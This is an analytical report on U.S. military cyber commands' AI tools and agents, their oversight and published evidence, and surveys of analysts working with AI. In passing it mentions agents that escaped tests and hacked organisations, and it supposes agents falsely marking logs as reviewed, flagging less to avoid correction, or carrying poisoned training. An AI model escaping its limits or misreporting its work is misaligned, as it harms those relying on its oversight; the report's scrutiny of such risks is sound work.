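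Central processing works only for networks that send their data to headquarters. Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, who then led U.S. Army Cyber Command, told AFCEA that investigating a network without the right sensors was "like walking into an empty room". If a private company owns a port's fuel pumps and the pumps' logs never reach the Army, AI at headquarters cannot search those logs for an intruder.

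Two programs analyze the stored data. NimbusAI, which Garrett calls a workflow engine, flags likely threats for a soldier. GuardianGPT is a chat interface that lets the soldier ask about the data in ordinary English. Together they also produce briefings for commanders. The soldier still has to judge whether a threat is real and decide how to intercept it. The officer in charge of integrating the platform told Garrett that one analyst can now "act as many". Garrett gives no figures to support this and does not explain how NimbusAI identifies threats.

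GuardianGPT could let soldiers search what the AI dropped, which Bass and Shives's proposal doesn't provide for. A soldier at the port could ask about failed logins on every controller that the pumps depend on, and might learn of the eleven wrong passwords. However, the program has to translate the question into a database search. If it searched the wrong hours or left out the generator, it would report that there was nothing to find, and people rarely check a reassuring answer. Showing the soldier which machines and times the search covered would make such a mistake easier to notice.

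### Panoptic Junction and the 87% figure

The only detection rate the command appears to have published, 87%, is for the prototype of Panoptic Junction (Roman, 2025, *Forging the Future*), not for NimbusAI or the AI agents the command began building in 2026.

Panoptic Junction watches for intruders who "live off the land", meaning they use a system's own legitimate tools, as Volt Typhoon does. It works in two steps, according to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*. First, AI reads the records that the Defense Department keeps when it approves a computer system, combines them with intelligence about current threats, and lists the risks that matter most for that network. A second set of AI functions then searches the network's event logs for signs of those risks.

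At the port, the first step might identify the backup generator as a likely target, and the second would then check its failed logins. This is a sensible way to decide what to keep. But if whoever filled in the port's records left out the generator, nothing would direct the tool to those logins.

The 87% is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks the tool faced. It would score 87% by finding 20 of 23 attacks or 870 of 1,000. With 23 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 95%.

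The number of false alarms matters as much. Suppose 200 of the port's 2 million overnight events come from an intruder and the tool flags 87% of them, or 174. If it also flags one in every 1,000 harmless events, it raises about 2,000 false alarms, and only 8% of its flags are real. If it flags one in every 10,000, it raises about 200 false alarms, and 47% of its flags are real. A team could work with the lower false alarm rate but might soon start ignoring the tool at the higher one.

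Barrett told DefenseScoop that everything the prototype missed was either a failed attack or activity that could pass as harmless. That may be a reasonable account of the prototype's misses, but it would be dangerous to excuse such misses when scoring a tool. An attacker who fails with eleven passwords may get in with the twelfth. An intruder who lives off the land tries to make every action look benign, so a tester who excused misses on that ground could excuse the intrusions the tool is supposed to catch.

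One aim of the 12-month pilot that followed was to reduce false positives. In August 2026, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said Panoptic Junction did "a really good job of identifying potential threats" and that the next step was to let it act on them, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. The Army has not published the pilot's false-positive rate, the figure that matters most for that step. A false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes if the tool only reports it, but could stop the port's fuel for 12 hours if the tool can isolate a server.

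Roman also reports that analysts using AI tools from the Army's Cyber Protection Brigade took minutes instead of days to find servers through which an opponent was secretly controlling machines. The servers were hidden in the traffic that computers use to look up internet addresses. This is better evidence than general praise because it shows that the tools found a real threat, though it doesn't show how many others they missed. Roman is the command's chief of public affairs, and her article also quotes her as a delighted user of another of the command's AI tools.

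### Task Force Lexington

In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten soldiers and civilians who build AI agents. By August it had created agents for several jobs, including data engineering and the analysis of individual computers. The command was also using 17 "agentic mission elements", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*. These search the Defense Department's network every day. The command has not revealed how many agents each one contains.

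The task force gives each agent a human job and trains it to the standard for that job. In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), Eubank, the command's head, says an agent has a qualification record like a soldier's and goes on a mission while a person watches. If it makes a mistake, people teach it the right way and it retrains.

*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October, the task force had "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made of agents. The agents practiced in a sandbox, an isolated test network, before people gradually let them into the Army's part of the real network. The task force was also sharing its tools with the Cyber Defense Command.

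Human job standards have a practical advantage because the Army already knows what a competent network analyst should be able to do. But tests for people focus on the mistakes people make. A soldier who can explain an intrusion in detail has almost certainly read the logs, while an agent might give an equally convincing explanation without reading them.

Analysts can also correct only the mistakes they notice. If an agent flags a harmless login, an analyst will investigate, find nothing and correct it, but there may be nothing to prompt a correction when the agent misses a real intruder. An agent trained this way could become better at avoiding false alarms without getting better at finding threats. It might even get worse at finding them, because the simplest way to raise fewer false alarms is to flag less. Planting intrusions in the data would give trainers some missed threats to correct.

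Ceder reports Eubank's claim that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 130 working days, so the agent would be about 65 times as fast. That is far above the roughly eightfold speedup in the ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated. A 65-fold speedup is possible, particularly if the job consisted of reading many similar records. But Eubank did not identify the task, say whether the officer worked on it full-time or compare the quality of the results. Checking the agent's work could also take up much of the time saved. If people needed four weeks to check it, the whole job would take 22 working days, still only about a sixth of the officer's time.

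Eubank also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". This is reassuring, especially after agents from several AI companies escaped from tests and hacked other organizations, but how reassuring depends on how much the agents have done. If they had completed 1,000 tasks without straying, the true rate of straying could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 17 mission elements doing 100 tasks a day each would produce about five incidents a day. An agent can also stay within its limits and still do its job badly, for example by marking the generator's logs as reviewed without opening them.

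### Who accepts the risk

The command's main rule is that people remain responsible for risk. Eubank said in August that the command had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". In military usage, assuming a risk means deciding to go ahead even though something may go wrong, and answering for it if it does. An agent might recommend isolating the pump server, but a person would have to assume the risk of stopping the fuel.

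The rule specifies who is responsible for a decision but not how closely that person must examine it. Officials have described the supervision in different ways. In August, Eubank said that people were "in and on the loop". In October, he said that all work was "human-in-the-loop", which would normally mean a person approves each action beforehand. But Ceder also reports that the agent teams check in with their human colleagues daily, and in Lawrence's account people check an agent's work before moving on to the next task. These reviews happen after the work, so they don't amount to prior approval unless the agents also ask permission before they change anything.

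A daily review may be enough for agents that only read logs, since reading does not disconnect anything, but it is much less suitable for agents that can block traffic. If an agent wrongly isolated the pump server just after the morning check, the port could be without fuel until the next day. The command could clarify this by listing which actions need approval and which need only a review.

The command plans to loosen the limits on its agents as they improve. A governance board within the command watches how the agents perform routine tasks and decides which tasks they may do unsupervised. Eubank told the October audience that the command had based its limits on human experience and was working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

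Approving an agent for one task at a time is much safer than releasing it for all work. The board could let an agent write situation reports without approval and still require permission for every change to a server. But the command has not published the standard an agent must meet. If the standard is a long period without visible mistakes, it will favor agents whose mistakes are hard to see. A better standard would require an agent to find a certain share of planted intrusions, and to pass the test again whenever the task force changed the underlying model.

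The loosening may also come sooner than the command once expected. In 2025, Roman described a plan with milestones ranging from AI that assists people to "semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033", but supervised agents were already searching the network a year later.

In August the command was also planning a "rigorous" training event to teach its staff the basics and limits of AI. That seems wise, although the surveys by Horowitz and Kahn give some reason to worry that people who know only a little about AI rely on it most.

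### Project Griffin and agents that can act

Project Griffin is a pilot program for agents that respond to cyberattacks. The Army asked companies for a system that takes in data from its network sensors and carries out defensive measures, at first with a human operator and "perhaps in the future, even autonomously", as Pugh put it. More than 100 companies applied. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology contractor, in October. The two awards total $2.6 million, so this is still a small trial.

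The Army's requirements for AI cybersecurity agents, described in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, are more concrete than anything published about Task Force Lexington. Administrators must be able to set a confidence threshold for each kind of action, stop pending actions within seconds, and reverse commands the agents have given. The system must record every action. The permitted actions fall into seven groups, ranging from temporarily blocking traffic to repairing software flaws.

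The confidence settings would put adjustable autonomy into practice. The staff at the port might let the system block an outside address at 60% confidence but require 95% before it changed the pump software. This works only if the reported confidence matches how often the system is right, which at 95% confidence would be about 95 cases in every 100. The right setting also depends on the mission, so someone would have to keep changing the settings as the division's plans changed. In the earlier example, isolating the pump server made sense whenever the chance of an intruder was above 20%, except on the night the tanks needed the fuel, when no probability was high enough to justify it.

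The undo function is valuable too, although reconnecting a server does not bring back the hours of fuel already lost. The record of actions may have a more serious gap, because a decision to ignore an event may not count as an action. A log of only blocks and repairs would not help anyone find the dismissed passwords. The Army could easily fix this by requiring the system to record what it dismissed on important machines, and why.

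*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, an offensive program that Army Cyber Command is still developing, using documents Biddle obtained. Its agents would move through an opponent's systems on their own and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently. The Army has picked a bid for the work, according to *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026). Someone could still accept the risk before releasing such an agent, but they would be accepting it for choices the agent had not yet made, on computers nobody had yet checked. People would still be following the rule that they accept all risk, but the rule would protect much less.

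### Cyber Command's trials and budget

Cyber Command, one level higher, has been running many small AI projects. Its roadmap contained more than 100 activities, starting with over 60 pilot projects and 26 new initiatives, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM Unveils AI Roadmap for Cyber Operations* (2024). An AI task force within the Cyber National Mission Force leads the work. According to SC Media's *US Cyber Command launches AI cyber ops project*, the task force uses 90-day pilots, supported by standardized, labeled data and a laboratory to evaluate the technology.

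A 90-day trial is long enough to learn whether analysts can use a tool and whether it saves them time, but it may be too short to reveal what the tool misses. At the large Polish heat plant, the first signs of an intruder came about nine months before the sabotage, so a tool that failed to detect the intruder could have completed a 90-day trial there without anyone noticing the miss.

Among dozens of pilots, some are also likely to look successful by luck. If 60 useless tools each had a 5% chance of looking good, about three would. Rudd told the Senate that many of the pilots were having "operational impacts today", but did not say how many had failed. An anonymous command official complained to Matishak that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing". If each unit also measures success in its own way, the command will struggle to tell which tools deserve wider use.

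Some of the tools seem to have found real threats. Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command integrates generative AI for enhanced cybersecurity operations* quotes Morgan Adamski, then the command's executive director, on a tool that monitors points in the department's network where known enemy methods may appear. She said it had helped to identify "previously unseen malicious activity". This deserves more weight than a claim about speed, but she did not say how much activity the tool found or how many false alarms it raised.

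The command requested $138 million for its AI program in fiscal year 2027, but expects to need less after that: $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* lists the program's four aims:

- In intelligence, process large amounts of data faster and track what opponents are doing.
- In offense, develop targets and plan missions faster, so that commanders have more options.
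- In defense, speed up the analysis of malware and standardize reports.
- Across all missions, provide what the other work depends on, such as trained models, staff training and checks that the AI is reliable.

The budget documents promise "measurable" improvements. For offense, they mostly suggest measures of speed and quantity, such as shorter targeting cycles. A tool that proposed twice as many targets could score well on these measures even if analysts had to reject half of its proposals. The documents mention reliability checks only under the last aim, and the command would do better to set an accuracy goal for each of the other three.

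Cyber Command's AI funding grew less suddenly than the jump from $5 million in fiscal year 2026 to $138 million suggests. In July 2025, Congress gave the command a separate $250 million for AI in a large tax and spending law, according to Defense One's *Pentagon gets millions for cyber in GOP reconciliation act* (2025). That was 50 times the 2026 request. The money may have been slow to reach projects, because the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the department for having committed only half of the law's defense funds almost a year later. Cyber Command may have been faster or slower than the department's average.

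Congress had not granted the $138 million by mid-November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft.

### Which models the commands use

The two commands have made different choices about whose AI to use. Army Cyber Command has "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable ones that companies sell. Eubank cited their cost and the lack of rules for governing AI. He also wanted to show that the work could be done without the largest companies, although other firms still support it.

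Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer until September 2026, told Axios that the command was building systems that could switch between models, in case operators wanted a specialized model or even an open-source one made in China. He did not say that the command was using a Chinese model. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*, the command and the National Security Agency have also formed a task force to work out how to use Silicon Valley's models safely on the most secret networks.

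Both approaches have drawbacks. The strongest commercial models have improved quickly at cyber tasks and at resisting hidden instructions, so Army Cyber Command may be giving up useful abilities. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because the command has not identified its models, and tests of well-known models may not apply to them. But an agent that reads logs all day can be very expensive to run, and a simpler model may be adequate for sorting them.

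Cyber Command's ability to switch models protects it if a supplier raises its prices or, like Anthropic, falls out with the Pentagon. But an error rate measured with one model does not apply to the next. If the command replaced its model three times a year, it would need to repeat its tests each time, and analysts would have to relearn when to doubt the output. A foreign model could also have been poisoned during training in ways that ordinary tests would miss.

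### Allies and China

Much less is public about other countries. For NATO and its members, the clearest examples are the AI agents at Crossed Swords and the Canadian tool at CWIX, both from exercises rather than daily operations. Rudd told the Senate that American allies and partners were all working on AI, but described none of their systems. Allied headquarters may well have something like Gabriel Nimbus, since large armed forces have the same problem with data and the same reasons for secrecy.

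American officials are the source of many public claims about China. Cyber Command states in its budget documents that China is investing heavily in AI, cloud computing and advanced analytics. The claim is quite plausible, but it appears in a request for money to keep up. Rudd added that opponents use AI for purposes similar to those of the United States.

The best evidence of actual use is still the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught using Claude. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* also cites the case as a sign of where cyber operations are heading. But a state-sponsored group is not necessarily part of the armed forces, and this one was spying on foreign organizations. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether Chinese headquarters process data for smaller military units, or how much those units trust what they receive.

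### The figures that are missing

American commands have published more about their systems, but almost all of it comes from officials who run the systems, want money for them or are recruiting companies to build them. None of the public accounts compares teams that had the AI with similar teams that did not. If a team finds more intruders after it gets NimbusAI, the cause could be the AI, better sensors, more experienced analysts or a rise in the number of intruders.

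The commands may have much better figures that they have not published. They have good reasons to keep some of them secret, since an opponent who knew which methods a tool missed would use those methods. But an overall rate reveals far less than a list of weaknesses, and the command has already published such a rate for Panoptic Junction. It could give the details to Congress's auditors in a classified report and publish only the totals.

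These figures would be the most useful:

| Figure | How to get it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intrusions found | Plant known intrusions and count those the system reports | Reveals what it silently drops |
| False alarms per analyst per day | Count the flags that turn out to be harmless | Shows whether a team can keep up |
| Total time per case | Include the time people spend checking and correcting | Prevents the AI's speed from standing in for the team's |
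| Share of agent proposals that people reject | Include some deliberately bad proposals | Shows whether approval involves real checking |
| Threats that units find in data headquarters dropped | Let some units search all the data | Tests the handover from headquarters to unit |

Readers also need the number of cases behind each figure. If a system found 87 of 100 planted intrusions, its true detection rate would probably lie between 79% and 92%, a range precise enough for many decisions.

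Army Cyber Command is unusually well placed to make the comparison, because it trains agents for the same jobs as its soldiers. It could give the same network data, with the same planted intrusions, to soldiers working alone, agents working alone and soldiers working with agents. Assigning soldiers at random to work with or without agents would separate the effect of the AI from differences in the soldiers' skill. The command could start with the task behind Eubank's claim about six months of work, and measure how long it takes to check the results as well as to do the task.

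## What cyber analysts say about working with AI

Bass and Shives's proposal needs analysts who will share tasks with AI, and many seem unwilling. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about how people and machines should divide tasks at two stages of incident response. The analysts wanted either people or machines to do the whole job, and had little desire for a mix of the two.

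In most human–machine teaming, the person and the AI share decisions, as when a soldier approves or vetoes an AI's recommendation to isolate the pump server. Someone who dislikes sharing decisions could redo the AI's work from the start, but that saves no time. They could also approve whatever the AI recommends, but then no one is checking its work.

A designer could respect the preference by assigning each task entirely to the AI or to people. At the port, an agent could deal with every alert on the guest wireless network while people investigated the pump server without its advice, so everyone would know who was responsible for what. Microsoft's phishing trial gives this approach some support, because its results suggest that analysts who read every report find about as many threats without the AI's verdicts as with them. But the approach doesn't work at a headquarters with 60 million events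 a night, because the AI has to sort them, so even the most serious cases begin as shared work. Tilbury and Flowerday advise organizations to introduce automation gradually, though their survey did not test whether this changes anyone's preferences.

In 2025, Hagen, Øverlier and Helkala reported on interviews with 19 cybersecurity professionals, 79% of whom favored a mix of people and AI over full automation. This is a milder view than the larger survey found, but the two may not conflict. An analyst who wants to fully automate log collection but have a person interpret the logs could reasonably call that a mix.

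### More time spent checking

For *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), ISC2, a membership organization that certifies cybersecurity professionals, asked 856 professionals who use AI how their work had changed over the past year. In the May 2026 survey, 65% said they spent more time deciding when to trust or act on the AI's recommendations, and 63% said they spent more time reviewing its output.

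The survey found that time spent checking AI output has grown without a clear fall in hands-on security work. Some 35% of respondents spent less time on hands-on tasks, 32% spent more and 33% reported no change. People may have saved the time elsewhere, such as on writing reports, or may be working more. The percentages also count people rather than hours, so someone who checks AI output for five more minutes a week counts the same as someone who checks it for ten more hours.

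Forty-eight percent of respondents said AI had reduced their stress, while 32% said it had increased it. Among those who reported more stress, 74% spent more time reviewing AI output, compared with 57% of those who reported less. The extra reviewing may cause the stress, or unreliable tools may cause both.

ISC2 also reports that 89% have seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes, but this figure may be too high. It comes from a question about whom organizations hold accountable for such outcomes, and it counts everyone except those who answered that they had not yet encountered one. The 89% would therefore include any respondents who described their employer's policy without having seen a mistake.

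### Alerts without reasons

Boughton and Reid, in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, surveyed 58 professionals in banking, healthcare, government and other sectors about AI in security operations centers (SOCs), where analysts watch an organization's networks. Only 19% had a high degree of trust in the AI's recommendations. One respondent wrote, "If I can't see why it flagged something, I don't act on it."

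A soldier with that attitude might ignore the 500-character message about the pump server because it leaves out the analyst's reason for the word "moderate". The soldier would then be relying on AI too little, which would help the intruder. Employers sometimes press people to rely on AI more. In the ISC2 survey, 24% said they were often or very often expected to act on AI output without fully understanding how the AI had produced it. Soldiers who receive a report from a higher headquarters are probably under more of this pressure than most civilians.

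Hagen and colleagues also name unexplained results and frequent false alarms as barriers to using AI, and report that 65% of analysts were skeptical of its alerts. They put automation bias at 47% and confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, at 37%. These percentages make the study sound bigger than it is, since 47% of 19 people is nine and 37% is seven. The 65% figure must have a different base, because no whole number out of 19 gives it. Even if the 19 had been a random sample of all analysts, the 79% who favored a mix would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 57% to 91%. Interviews are also a poor way to measure automation bias, because people who accept an answer without checking it often don't notice doing so.

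Analysts' satisfaction with an alert filter is similarly hard to interpret. One of Boughton and Reid's respondents was pleased that AI had cut daily alerts from 500 to 50, most of which now mattered. The respondent was judging only the filter's precision, which is the share of remaining alerts that matter. If just 1% of the 450 alerts it removed were real, the team would be missing four or five threats a day.

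### Fear of missed attacks

Some professionals worry about this. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. All the interviewees had used large language models. They included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers, who attack their own organization's systems to find weaknesses.

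The researchers showed interviewees five risks of AI models, including invented facts and leaks of private data. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could let a real attack through. One security chief said the problem had shifted from false alarms, previously the main complaint in such centers, to missed attacks.

A manager described how a model might end up making more and more of the decisions without anybody deciding that it should. The tool works well, so someone skips a review, and when nothing goes wrong they skip another. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check a model's output. The real number could be higher because, as Thurner and colleagues acknowledge, people may exaggerate how carefully they check.

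Most interviewees wanted models to err toward false alarms and leave the final check to people. That fits the experiments, in which people handled an AI's false alarms better than its misses. But an overloaded headquarters has little time to check extra false alarms.

The interviewees also didn't always do what they recommended. Almost all thought they could easily prevent leaks by running models on their own computers, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services. Nearly everyone mentioned connecting a model to a store of relevant documents to reduce its errors, but only one person had a system that did this. Their statements about always keeping a person in the loop therefore deserve some doubt too.

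### What analysts did with an AI's drafts

Records of real work are a useful check on these statements. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied the security center of a large American university for 14 months. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an AI agent that gathered evidence about an alert and drafted a report. The agent could read data but not change anything. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts from late April to the end of July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of the alerts.

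The analysts tended to accept a draft almost whole or discard it, much as Tilbury and Flowerday's survey would suggest. In 59 cases, the final report matched the draft by at least 95%, and in only 21 did the match fall between 75% and 95%. The analysts rarely worked on a case together with the agent. In 91 of the 108 cases, they sent it no messages after the opening request.

They did keep the decision for themselves, as most analysts say they want to. This table compares the agent's verdicts with those the analysts filed:

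| Agent's draft verdict | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them toward "benign". Many of these changes were sensible. Of the 26 uncertain cases they closed as benign, 15 involved a service for reaching a private computer from outside the network. The agent treated this as suspicious, but the analysts knew that students there often set up such connections. A distant headquarters would lack this kind of local knowledge.

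But the analysts never overturned any of the agent's 38 "benign" verdicts. All 38 may have been right, since most alerts at a university are harmless. However, nobody independently rechecked the cases and the researchers planted no errors, so if the agent had cleared a real intruder and the analyst had agreed, the records would not show the mistake. Analysts say they fear missed attacks most, yet in this study they visibly questioned only the agent's warnings. Banstola and colleagues suggest that their observations ease the concern about over-trust, because the analysts read the drafts, changed verdicts and caught some errors. This evidence supports their view for the agent's false alarms, but not for its misses.

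One analyst said that trusting the agent more would require seeing how it reached its conclusions, and the group's use of the agent was consistent with that. The analysts used it on only three alerts in the first four weeks. After the researchers added screenshots of the sources it had consulted, the analysts used it on 105 alerts in the next nine weeks, though other improvements may have contributed. Analysts can use the screenshots to check that the evidence in a report is real, but not to find out what the agent didn't look up.

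Claims about saving time are less certain. The three main users all said the agent made them faster, and the recorded times are consistent with this for two of them. The third reported saving ten minutes per case, but this analyst's median time with the agent was 20.6 minutes. The analyst had earlier estimated that a routine case took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30. The recorded times included interruptions, so the claim may still be true.

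### Loss of skill

By the last two weeks, one analyst at the university told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the agent). An analyst who depends on an AI this much may eventually lose the ability to check it. To see that the AI should have kept the eleven wrong passwords at the port, someone needs to know how often people there mistype a password and how many tries they usually need, which people learn by reading a lot of dull logs.

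One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared the problem to reading paper maps, which few people can still do, and expected it to get much worse over time. Others pointed out that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although many people think models help beginners most.

So far these are mostly predictions. Of ISC2's respondents, 37% said AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace and 36% said it had not. However, 56% thought it had reduced the need for entry-level staff, and most people learn triage in entry-level jobs. Another question found that 62% did not think AI had reduced the need for basic skills, but ISC2 has an interest in that answer because it certifies such skills. None of these studies tested whether analysts who had used AI for a year had become worse at working without it.

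AI could even improve some people's skills. Several of Boughton and Reid's respondents said they now spent less time on routine alerts and more on hunting for threats. Analysts may well learn more from difficult cases than from more easy ones, though this argument is much stronger for those who already have experience with easy cases.

The university center gave the agent only to analysts whom its managers considered experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months. The rule was meant to keep users from missing the agent's errors, but it also made newcomers learn triage by hand. Student analysts stay for only one or two years, so if the center gave everyone the agent from the first day, within about two years almost none of its student analysts would have learned the work without it. An army could copy the rule, but each recruit would work more slowly for half a year.

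### Military plans for automation and training

Nearly all the people in these studies were civilians, so the findings may not apply to soldiers. The university's analysts chose when to use the agent, which had no official approval, and used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues suspect that this made them more careful. Soldiers may instead be ordered to use a system that their command has approved. Civilian employees can also choose not to use a tool. *We Really Need the Help of AI*, based on 15 interviews at a large international financial organization, found that staff often did not use the AI tools available to them, partly because of mistrust and worries about their jobs.

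Surveys of officers tend to cover topics other than working with AI. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* covers whether students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 found military uses of AI and cyber warfare acceptable. An officer could approve of AI in principle and still not know when to doubt an alert.

American officials hope to automate far more than most analysts say they want. Brian Hermann, who heads cyber acquisition at the Defense Information Systems Agency, has long wanted to automate 75 to 80% of what a defensive cyber operator does each day, according to MeriTalk. He does not expect to need fewer people, because the operators would move to harder threats. At first they would approve each defensive rule the AI proposed, and later let some rules take effect automatically. Hermann conceded that the Defense Department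 does not yet know how to be confident in such decisions, or sure that an opponent has not hijacked them.

The 75 to 80% figure is a goal, not a measurement, and it leaves out checking time. If AI did 30 hours of an operator's 40-hour week and checking took a fifth as long as doing the work, the operator would still save 24 hours. But beginners would get less practice. A recruit who would have sorted 4,000 alerts by hand in the first year would sort only 800 to 1,000.

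In November 2026, Mark Gorak, a senior Pentagon official responsible for the cyber workforce, announced that AI would be a "fundamental requirement" in training for all 79 of the department's cybersecurity roles (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). The department is short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, a much broader group than the 61,000 whom GAO counted. If civilians are any guide, this training is needed, since 57% of Boughton and Reid's respondents had had no formal training in AI. Gorak did not say whether the training would cover how to catch an AI's mistakes or how to work without it.

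He also wants to hire people for their skills rather than their degrees or years of experience. Candidates would do the job's tasks on a cyber range under a strict time limit, and he encouraged them to use AI. This realistically tests how someone will work on a normal day, but a candidate could pass by accepting a good model's correct answers, and the eight soldiers at the port may have to work without AI if they lose their link to headquarters. The department could add one part without AI and another in which the AI has wrongly cleared an intruder, and give both to applicants and, every year, to serving analysts.
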